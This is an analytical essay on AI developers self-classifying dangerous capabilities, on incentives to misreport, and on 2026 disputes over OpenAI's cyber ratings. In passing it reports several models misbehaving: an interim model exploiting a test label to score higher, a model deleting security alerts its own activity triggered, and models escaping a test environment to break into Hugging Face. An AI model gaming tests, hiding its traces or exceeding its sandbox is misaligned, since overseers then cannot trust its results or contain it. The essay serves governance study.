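# Developer self-classification of dangerous AI capabilities, and public registration as a way to contest it

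## What is self-classification, and how does a developer reach a verdict?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Under self-classification, the company itself then decides whether a model has reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards. This practice grew out of voluntary policies that the companies began publishing in 2023. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on such policies.

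A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A *capability threshold* is a written description of the level of capability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, paraphrased, is that the model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

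If the company puts its model below the line, it has made a *negative classification*, and the extra duties do not apply. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. A *safety framework* like this one sets out a company's thresholds, tests and safeguards. The company publishes the results for a particular model in a *system card*, a report released with the model.

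*Public registration* would mean entering the verdict and the reasons for it in a register that anyone can read. An entry might record that a model fell below a biology threshold because it scored 41% on a laboratory test for which the company had set the cutoff at 54%. The verdict is *contestable* if a virologist who thinks 54% is too high can challenge the entry before a body that must respond and can change the verdict. The virologist can read a system card, but it doesn't provide a way to object.

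### From threat model to system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because OpenAI reached a different verdict in each of the three areas it tracks. It classified the model as Critical (the top level) in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. For biology, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that helps a scientist work out why an experiment failed. The rest of the assessment depends on this hypothesis. If novices get stuck elsewhere, such as in buying materials, even a good test of laboratory troubleshooting measures the wrong thing.

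Next the company picks its tests and gives each one an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level being tested. Where it can, OpenAI bases this score on human performance. Twelve scientists with PhDs took TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% became the threshold. Three new tests for the Critical level in biology had no human baseline, so OpenAI set provisional thresholds with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Tests can also become unreliable, and OpenAI retired one on protein binding partly because interim versions of the model had used a label containing "single_true" to work out how many answers were correct.

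The developer then tries to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for the highest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps) and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI still treats any result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. A company that tries less hard will get lower scores, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell how hard it tried. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions on elicitation in seven of twelve developers' policies. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the admission is still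 on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the resulting error was probably small.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. Even when a score is above the line, the group makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the automated scores all stay under their lines, the group may recommend nothing further, so a negative classification can rest on automated tests alone. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and the company publishes the results, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

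### Counting refusals as right answers

Astra's biology verdict shows how much can turn on a scoring rule. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore counted refusals as successes, to get a cautious upper bound. These are the four tests for the High level:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes |
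|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Only the tacit-knowledge test changes sides. It has 60 questions, so its two scores imply 38 right answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete replies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. That rule would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%. The same answers can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on how the tester chooses to count refusals.

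OpenAI's rule errs toward caution, which is probably the right direction for a safety test. But under this rule, a model's measured capability can rise because the model has become more reluctant to answer. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training. An outside commentator reached much the same view in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, and lowered their estimate of Astra's abilities. A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version, one not trained to refuse. OpenAI used such a version on tests for the Critical level in biology, but for these four tests it published only raw and adjusted scores.

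With the adjustment, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

### Thresholds to count and thresholds to judge

Some thresholds need much less of this. The usual example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone with the developer's hardware records could multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed, and should get close to the developer's own figure. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and nobody can determine from it alone whether a model can help make a weapon.

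A numerical threshold can still depend on the developer's judgement. In 2024 Anthropic committed to repeating its full assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. A developer can get the raw compute from its records, but it has to estimate the efficiency gains.

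OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is at the other extreme. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The developer has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

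The evidence on Astra left room for both questions. In OpenAI's trials, the model broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold, which seems a reasonable and cautious reading. A company that favoured the opposite conclusion could have cited the lack of a successful attack in Irregular's tests and argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many".

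Putting a number in a threshold does not necessarily make it easier to apply. One way to cross the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is to double the rate of AI progress. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold effective scale-up in a year, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. But someone still has to estimate what the rate would have been without AI's help, and judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the difference. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

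### "Meets" and "cannot rule out"

On 7 August, four weeks before the Astra card came out, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. This verdict differs from "meets the threshold" because it is a claim about the evidence rather than the model, and a company can reach it much earlier, while tests are still running.

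The weaker finding led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that fell short of its tightened security requirements, extend monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and strengthen the protection of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model). If a company waits for a finding of "meets" before taking any of these steps, the model may spend weeks in internal use under weaker safeguards.

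A company can also judge a model to be below a threshold while admitting doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The public would not learn of such doubts if it were told only that a model was "below threshold".

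### Who decides, who may object, and who checks

Of the three framework versions current in late 2026, OpenAI's is the oldest. Its version 2 dates from April 2025, though OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026, and Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

All three companies make the decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final determination. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead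 depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks regardless. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. Its governance section is three sentences long, and the outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin. When a Google model reaches an early-warning "alert threshold", the company may move that threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the real one and the risks remain acceptable.

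The objection procedures that developers describe are for employees. OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. Anthropic's written policy goes further. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and shares unredacted versions with at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the recipients of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer include a board member. Google DeepMind's governance section mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. None of the three gives outsiders a right to challenge a verdict and get an answer.

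Outsiders supply evidence, as SecureBio and Irregular did for Astra, but this does not validate the developer's conclusion. OpenAI commits to independent testing only if a suitable tester is available and it judges that the launch warrants testing. Google DeepMind brings in external experts "as needed". Anthropic has the most developed provision: reviewers with no financial interest in the company, whom the trust must approve, receive an almost unredacted report and publish their disagreements. However, this review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if the public version is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI research threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model does not cross that threshold, outside review of its reasoning is therefore compulsory only at the trust's request. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably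 have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate.

This weakness is industry-wide. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. They found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They also concluded that without binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

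The scores should be read with some caution. The team that assigned them works at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management, and its criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the assessment. The team graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since, so their December 2025 scores apply to older versions. Still, a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median, and the gap was widest in governance.

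## Why let developers classify their own models, and when do they have reason to be honest?

The usual defence of self-classification is that the developer knows more about its model than anyone else. Its staff trained the model, can run versions that rarely refuse requests, and can start testing long before release. A government agency would have to get access to the model, hire people who understand it, and finish its tests before the developer moved on to the next version.

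Regulators in other industries have faced a similar problem. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that require a firm to analyse its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them. An agency can instead prescribe particular equipment, which works best when firms are much alike and their technology is stable. It can also limit the result, such as tonnes of a pollutant, if it can measure that cheaply. Neither approach works well when firms vary a lot and results are hard to measure, and they think the agency may then do better to make firms plan.

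One of their examples is meat processing, where a laboratory can test for bacteria but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. American rules from the late 1990s therefore require processors to identify the steps where they can control contamination, set a limit for each step and keep records. Chemical accidents are a harder case because they are rare and no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely. Severe harm from AI poses a similar problem, since nobody wants to wait until someone makes a weapon to find out whether a model can help make one.

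Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI. They point out that regulators can know less than developers, and that uniform tests are hard to design for general-purpose models because people use them in many ways. Regulators can still give an AI braking system in a car the same test as any other brake.

An agency's limited capacity is a weaker reason for self-classification when it comes to the most capable models. The federal rule on chemical processes covers more than 25,000 American facilities, and no agency could study each one closely. METR's comparison of AI safety policies covered twelve developers, a far more manageable number. But developers would still know more about their models than an agency would. OpenAI found that interim versions of Astra had exploited a label in one of its tests, and an outsider who saw only the scores would probably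 have missed this.

At most, this argument supports letting the developer make the first assessment, not the final decision. A meat processor writes its own plan, but inspectors can read its records, take their own samples and find it in violation. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. Coglianese and Crum would likewise let regulators see a developer's documents and bring in outside auditors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls its version "trust but verify". It says policy should draw on the industry's expertise, with independent checks on its safety claims.

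The record of such rules is mixed. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the type of meat, after the new rules took effect. These are before-and-after figures, so something else may explain part of the fall. But when the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and at 42 the firm's own hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but many of them could only check whether a firm followed its plan and lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was good. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

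*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* raises a different worry, that AI risk management will come to suit the workflows and technical experts of large companies without reducing harm enough. If so, a developer may run its tests competently but have chosen the wrong ones.

### What an honest verdict costs

Rating a model "above the threshold" delays the developer's work and costs it money. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra before it had settled on a rating. The developer may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. The people who decide the rating work for the company that bears these losses.

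Coglianese and Lazer see the same conflict in food safety. A firm's expertise helps it find hazards that an inspector would miss, so it can also keep those hazards to itself. The firm has some reason to be careful, since a company known for making people ill won't stay in business long. But investigators often struggle to trace contaminated food to a particular plant, which weakens this incentive. Harm involving AI could also be hard to trace to a particular model, especially if an attacker had used several.

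None of this means that developers usually lie. OpenAI gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating even though it had reasonable arguments for a lower one. But the next such rating may cost the developer much more, or the developer may have less money to spare, so relying on goodwill every time would be unwise.

### When does understating pay?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a firm knows it has broken a rule and must decide whether to report itself. Arun Malik's 1993 paper on pollution was an early analysis. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) independently developed a general model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*.

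In their model, a violator compares the penalty for confessing with the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose the fine is $100,000 and the regulator catches one violator in five. Staying silent then costs $20,000 on average, so a violator who cares only about the average will confess if the penalty for confessing is $20,000 or less. If the regulator sets that penalty at exactly $20,000, breaking the rule costs as much as before, so deterrence is unchanged, but the regulator spends less because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a fixed $20,000 instead of risking a $100,000 fine.

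Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds cleanup as a benefit of self-reporting. A firm that keeps quiet cleans up only if the authorities catch it, while one that reports itself can start at once. For AI, the equivalent is adding the missing safeguards. If outsiders expose only one in five wrong classifications, the other four models stay in use with safeguards that are too weak.

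Building a very capable model is not an offence, and the developer classifies every model whether or not anything is wrong. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, separates "self-policing", where a firm volunteers that it has broken a rule, from "self-reporting", where it routinely supplies information about its conduct. Self-classification is closer to self-reporting, so the main question is whether the report is correct.

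The same comparison still applies. A developer that knows its model is above a threshold, and cares only about money, gains by calling it "below" if:

L > q(F + R)

Here L is the cost of the higher verdict, including delay and extra safeguards. q is the chance that someone exposes the error, and F is the fine that follows. R is the commercial loss from exposure, such as cancelled contracts and the expense of adding safeguards in a hurry.

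Suppose the higher verdict would cost a company $50 million and the chance of exposure is 0.2. The fine and the commercial loss together must exceed $250 million to deter the company, because a fifth of $250 million is $50 million. If the chance of exposure rises to 0.6, the required total falls to about $83 million.

If the fine is $1 million and the chance of exposure is 0.2, the fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of understating, which saves the company $50 million. Understating would be profitable unless the commercial loss from exposure exceeded $249 million. Even if exposure were certain, that loss would have to exceed $49 million to make understating unprofitable. In this model, a fine of that size hardly affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on q and R.

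Disclosure can make errors easier to find and worse for the developer's reputation. If a company publishes only "below threshold", its own employees are best placed to expose an error. Once it also publishes its tests, scores and cutoffs, a virologist or a rival can look for mistakes. A specific, dated claim is also more embarrassing to get wrong than a vague one, and customers can compare it with information that emerges later.

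How much R would rise is less certain. Customers who learn that a food company hid contamination find out that its product is worse than they thought, but those who learn that an AI company understated a dangerous capability find out that its product is more powerful, and some might not mind. The loss would probably have to come from governments, insurers and large businesses that care whether they can trust the company's statements.

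A much larger fine would also help, but the more a company stands to lose from exposure, the more it will do to prevent it, perhaps by restricting outside testing or writing less down. Stafford describes later work by Innes on violators who spend money to avoid detection. If such efforts lower q, the chance of detection, the higher fine loses some of its deterrent effect.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator can also reduce the penalty for confessing. This is harder with AI, because much of L is the cost of the safeguards. If a regulator waived the safeguards to reward honesty, it would get an accurate classification but leave the model badly protected. It could reduce L in other ways, such as reviewing the safeguards quickly so that the company loses less time.

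Kaplow and Shavell's model also implies that when people can report anything from no harm to very serious harm, the regulator should check most often those who report none, because a person who has done something serious gains most by claiming to have done nothing. The AI equivalent of reporting no harm is a negative classification. By contrast, Anthropic's rules on outside review are stricter for a model that the company places above its AI research threshold.

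### Reasons not to look

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the correct classification of its model. In practice it has to find out, and it can decide how hard to try. Kaplow and Shavell mention in passing that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) centre their analysis on this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing*.

The brewer Coors carried out a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. Other firms could reasonably conclude that they were better off not reviewing their own operations.

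Pfaff and Sanchirico describe two decisions that a regulator has to influence. A firm first decides whether to investigate, then whether to fix any problems it finds. But investigating leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make it easier for the regulator to catch whatever the firm doesn't fix.

Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm. The regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. (The percentages are from Pfaff and Sanchirico's example.) A fine of about $33 million gives a firm that has investigated the right incentive to fix the problem, because its expected penalty, 30% of $33 million, about equals the harm. But under the same fine, a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only about $5 million, half as much.

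Raising the fine for everyone doesn't solve this, because the penalty would then be too high for a firm that looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for firms that have not investigated. In this example the fine would be about $67 million for a firm that didn't look and $33 million for one that did. Both would expect to pay $10 million, so a firm would gain nothing by not looking.

A firm may also avoid looking for problems if it would have to act on what it finds. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the firm and a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator would force it to fix for $2 million. On average the firm expects to lose $100,000, even before paying for the study, so it doesn't look.

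The two effects can combine in AI. Suppose the invented developer, for which the higher verdict costs $50 million, would lose $300 million through the fine and lost business if it were exposed. If it knows that its model is above the threshold, it will say so, because a 0.2 chance of losing $300 million costs $60 million on average, which is more than the $50 million cost of the higher verdict.

Now suppose the company only suspects, with a probability of 30%, that the model is above the threshold, and that a proper test costs $2 million. Testing and reporting honestly would cost it $17 million on average: $2 million for the test, plus 30% of $50 million. If it skips the test and declares the model "below", there are no test results to leak, so assume that the chance of exposing an error falls to 10%. Its expected cost is then 0.3 × 0.1 × $300 million, or $9 million. The penalty is large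 enough to make the company report honestly when it knows the model is above the threshold, but it is still better off not testing when it is unsure.

A separate penalty for not testing would fix this. In this example, it would need to cost the company at least $8 million on average, much less than the $300 million. It should also be easier to enforce, since an inspector can see that a required test is missing without first working out what the model can do.

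A token test is harder to deal with. A company can run every test on the list but put little effort into elicitation. Pfaff and Sanchirico expected regulators to have trouble observing effort, so they proposed three indirect signs of it.

One is how the regulator caught the firm. In the article's example, the regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases where it catches a firm that investigated, but in only 20% where the firm had not. It could therefore charge four-thirds of the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, so that either kind of firm expects to pay exactly the harm it caused. (The article prints "one-third", apparently by mistake, since the calculation works only with four-thirds.) For AI, this would mean a much larger fine for a wrong verdict when the developer has no serious test records to support it.

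This approach is weak if the documents show that the company knew the truth and hid it. Few people would accept a discount in that case, and a false public statement probably needs its own penalty.

Disclosure is another sign of effort. A firm that reports what it found pays less than it would expect to pay if it kept quiet, so any firm that has investigated will want to report. This works only if the regulator can verify the report. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm could disclose its milder violations to draw attention away from the serious ones, and a developer could similarly publish the tests on which its model scored lowest.

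The last proposal is to add a penalty for harms that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had known about them. By punishing ignorance, this rule reverses the usual practice in criminal law of punishing people more severely for what they knew. A developer might pay extra for missing a capability that an ordinary test would have revealed and a cheap safeguard would have contained. To set the amount, the regulator would need a good idea of what the safeguard costs and how much testing raises the chance of exposure. Environmental regulators could estimate both from thousands of firms, but an AI regulator would mostly be guessing because there are only a dozen or so developers.

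### Honest mistakes and inflated ratings

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still misclassify it, because someone may find a better way to use the model a month after release. Penalizing every wrong classification would punish this developer along with one that didn't try. It would also give an honest developer a reason to keep quiet about mistakes it discovers.

Vague thresholds make it harder to tell honest companies from dishonest ones. When a threshold depends on a word like OpenAI's "many", a company that wants a lower classification can interpret the word in a way that produces one, and may sincerely believe that interpretation.

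Vague wording also makes the penalty a weaker deterrent. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that outsiders challenge a wrong verdict, but only half of those challenges succeed because the wording is open to argument. The chance of a successful challenge, q, is then 0.3, and the combined fine and commercial loss needed to deter a wrong verdict worth $50 million to the developer rises from about $83 million to $167 million.

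More precise wording would help, up to a point. Coglianese and Lazer note that inspectors cannot enforce vague criteria consistently, while very detailed criteria remove the flexibility that was the reason for letting firms plan. The Food and Drug Administration handles this by adding detailed but optional guidance to its general rules for seafood. A processor may use a different method if it can show scientifically that the method is adequate. An AI regulator could likewise publish a standard test and let a developer substitute its own if the developer shows that the substitute is at least as demanding.

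Some incentives push a developer towards a rating that is too high. If it has already built the safeguards for an earlier model, giving the next model the same rating may cost very little. Suppose rating the model "above" the threshold costs an extra $5 million, and the developer sees a 10% chance that this rating is correct. If it rates the model "below" and is wrong, it has a 60% chance of being exposed and losing $250 million in fines and business. Rating the model "below" then costs $15 million on average, so the developer will choose "above" even though it thinks this is probably wrong.

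This may be sensible caution, and OpenAI's "precautionary" High rating for Astra in biology could be defended the same way. But a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the company found a dangerous capability or saw no reason to argue for a lower rating.

A high rating can also be good publicity, because it suggests that the company has built something unusually powerful. If the attention is worth more than the safeguards cost, L is negative and the company gains from exaggerating. Heavier penalties for understatement do nothing to prevent exaggeration and may encourage it. It is hard to know how often companies exaggerate, because a cautious company would publish the same rating.

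Exaggerated ratings harm people such as vaccine researchers, whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer, and make later warnings less believable. But understatement is worse, because it can leave a dangerous model without the protection it needs, while exaggeration mostly leads to unnecessary precautions. A regulator with limited staff should therefore spend most of its time on negative classifications, as Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests, and check a sample of the high ratings as well.

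## How have outsiders disputed developers' classifications so far?

The best-documented disputes took place in 2026 and concerned OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings. In the first, critics accepted the High rating but argued that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard its own framework requires at that level.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguard

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and exercises in which the model had to break into a simulated network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and it completed 12 of the 15 network exercises, compared with 8 for the version before it. OpenAI didn't think this proved High capability,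 because the tests leave out much of what a real attack on a well-defended target involves. But it could not rule High out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group was also alleging that OpenAI had broken the law.

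The argument depends on where a condition appears in a table. For each rating, OpenAI lists the capability, the risk it creates, and the safeguards in separate columns. For High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model might get around the company's monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

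OpenAI replied that the columns should be read together. On its reading, the danger arises only if a model has both skills, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the safeguard. It admitted in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

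The critics' reading seems to fit the framework's text better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The framework lists arguments OpenAI might use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and one of them is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore something OpenAI would have to demonstrate in a safeguards report, and it would be odd if the same fact also excused the company from writing the report. In support of OpenAI's reading, the framework calls these safeguards "risk-specific" and has the company start by working out how a harm could plausibly come about.

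Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still needed to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. That conclusion was itself a negative classification, and it was poorly supported. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line work. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks of how well models complete tasks on their own.

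The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote there that the network exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. In one exercise it deleted the security alerts that its own activity had set off, which is close to the behaviour that misalignment safeguards are meant to catch. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra.

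OpenAI handled uncertainty in opposite ways in the same document. It assumed that the model had High capability in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model fell short on long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure reliably either. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have required the safeguard.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they happened, so the monitoring couldn't stop a harmful one. OpenAI said this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the critics were right that the framework required such a report, OpenAI probably could not have met that requirement at the time.

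Nobody with authority settled the matter in public. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Johnston called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which write their own plans, may change them as needed, and only have to follow them and be honest about them. OpenAI could have published a revised framework before the release, but it left the framework unchanged and put a note in the system card.

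That same month, February, Anthropic instead changed its written policy, removing a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer, while less careful ones carried on, might leave the world less safe. Anyone can compare the old policy with the new one, even if many people will dislike the change. By contrast, outsiders learned how OpenAI interpreted its own table only when the company needed that interpretation to justify a release.

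### Did the models in the Hugging Face incident reach Critical?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released with a High rating, and a more capable, unreleased prototype.

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. Within days, several critics said that this level had been reached. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes three of them. Calvin thought the prototype appeared to meet the definition and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston said a plain reading of the framework supported a Critical rating. Peter Wildeford, head of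 policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works.

A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. A flaw's severity is roughly how much damage or control it allows an attacker. Read literally, the phrase means that a model could exploit many serious flaws and still not qualify because it hadn't shown that it could exploit the most severe kind. Johnston conceded this, though he believed the models had crossed the line. He suggested that OpenAI might require a model to exploit a flaw that gives control of the core of an operating system. The framework doesn't define the severity levels, so outsiders cannot say whether the flaws exploited in July were severe enough.

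The phrase also makes it very hard for any single incident to prove that a model is Critical. An incident shows what a model did to one or two targets over a few days, but showing that a model meets a standard of "all" or "many" requires testing it on a wide range of systems under controlled conditions. Only OpenAI and the testers it invites can do that with an unreleased prototype, so a critic who relies on this part of the definition has to ask the company for the evidence.

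Critics seem to have a stronger case under the other route to Critical, a novel attack on hardened targets, because it doesn't depend on severity levels and the model needs only a general goal. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and California's attorney general later said the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems.

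The remaining question is whether the test environment was "hardened". OpenAI had described it as highly isolated. If it was, the models had beaten a well-defended system, which supports a Critical rating. If it was weak, the escape is weaker evidence of the models' capabilities and stronger evidence of poor security at the company. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, sent on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) took the second view and faulted the company for failing to confirm that the environment was secure.

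Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that outside tests before the incident had already given good reason to expect this level of ability. Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, and that some of these flaws had significant potential impact. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the model could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network. These results are better evidence of breadth than the break-in because they cover more targets. However, they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was Critical, because Epoch AI was asking whether the models could have carried out this attack, and an attack of this kind may be possible well below OpenAI's highest level.

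OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the threshold. It promised a technical report, and on 28 July it added that, under the framework, it would take the results of its review to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. It also wrote that it had never meant to release the prototype, and that it had deactivated it and closed it off to researchers.

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High and not Critical, but it gave no reasons that addressed the July incident. OpenAI did not state a classification for the prototype in its announcements of 21 July, 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. On 1 September it called Astra the first model that it was designating as Critical, so it evidently had not given the prototype that rating by then. It may have judged the prototype to be High, or it may never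 have finished the assessment.

Rating the prototype is useful even though it has been deactivated. It is the best available test of how OpenAI interprets its threshold, and the people who will train its successors work under the same framework.

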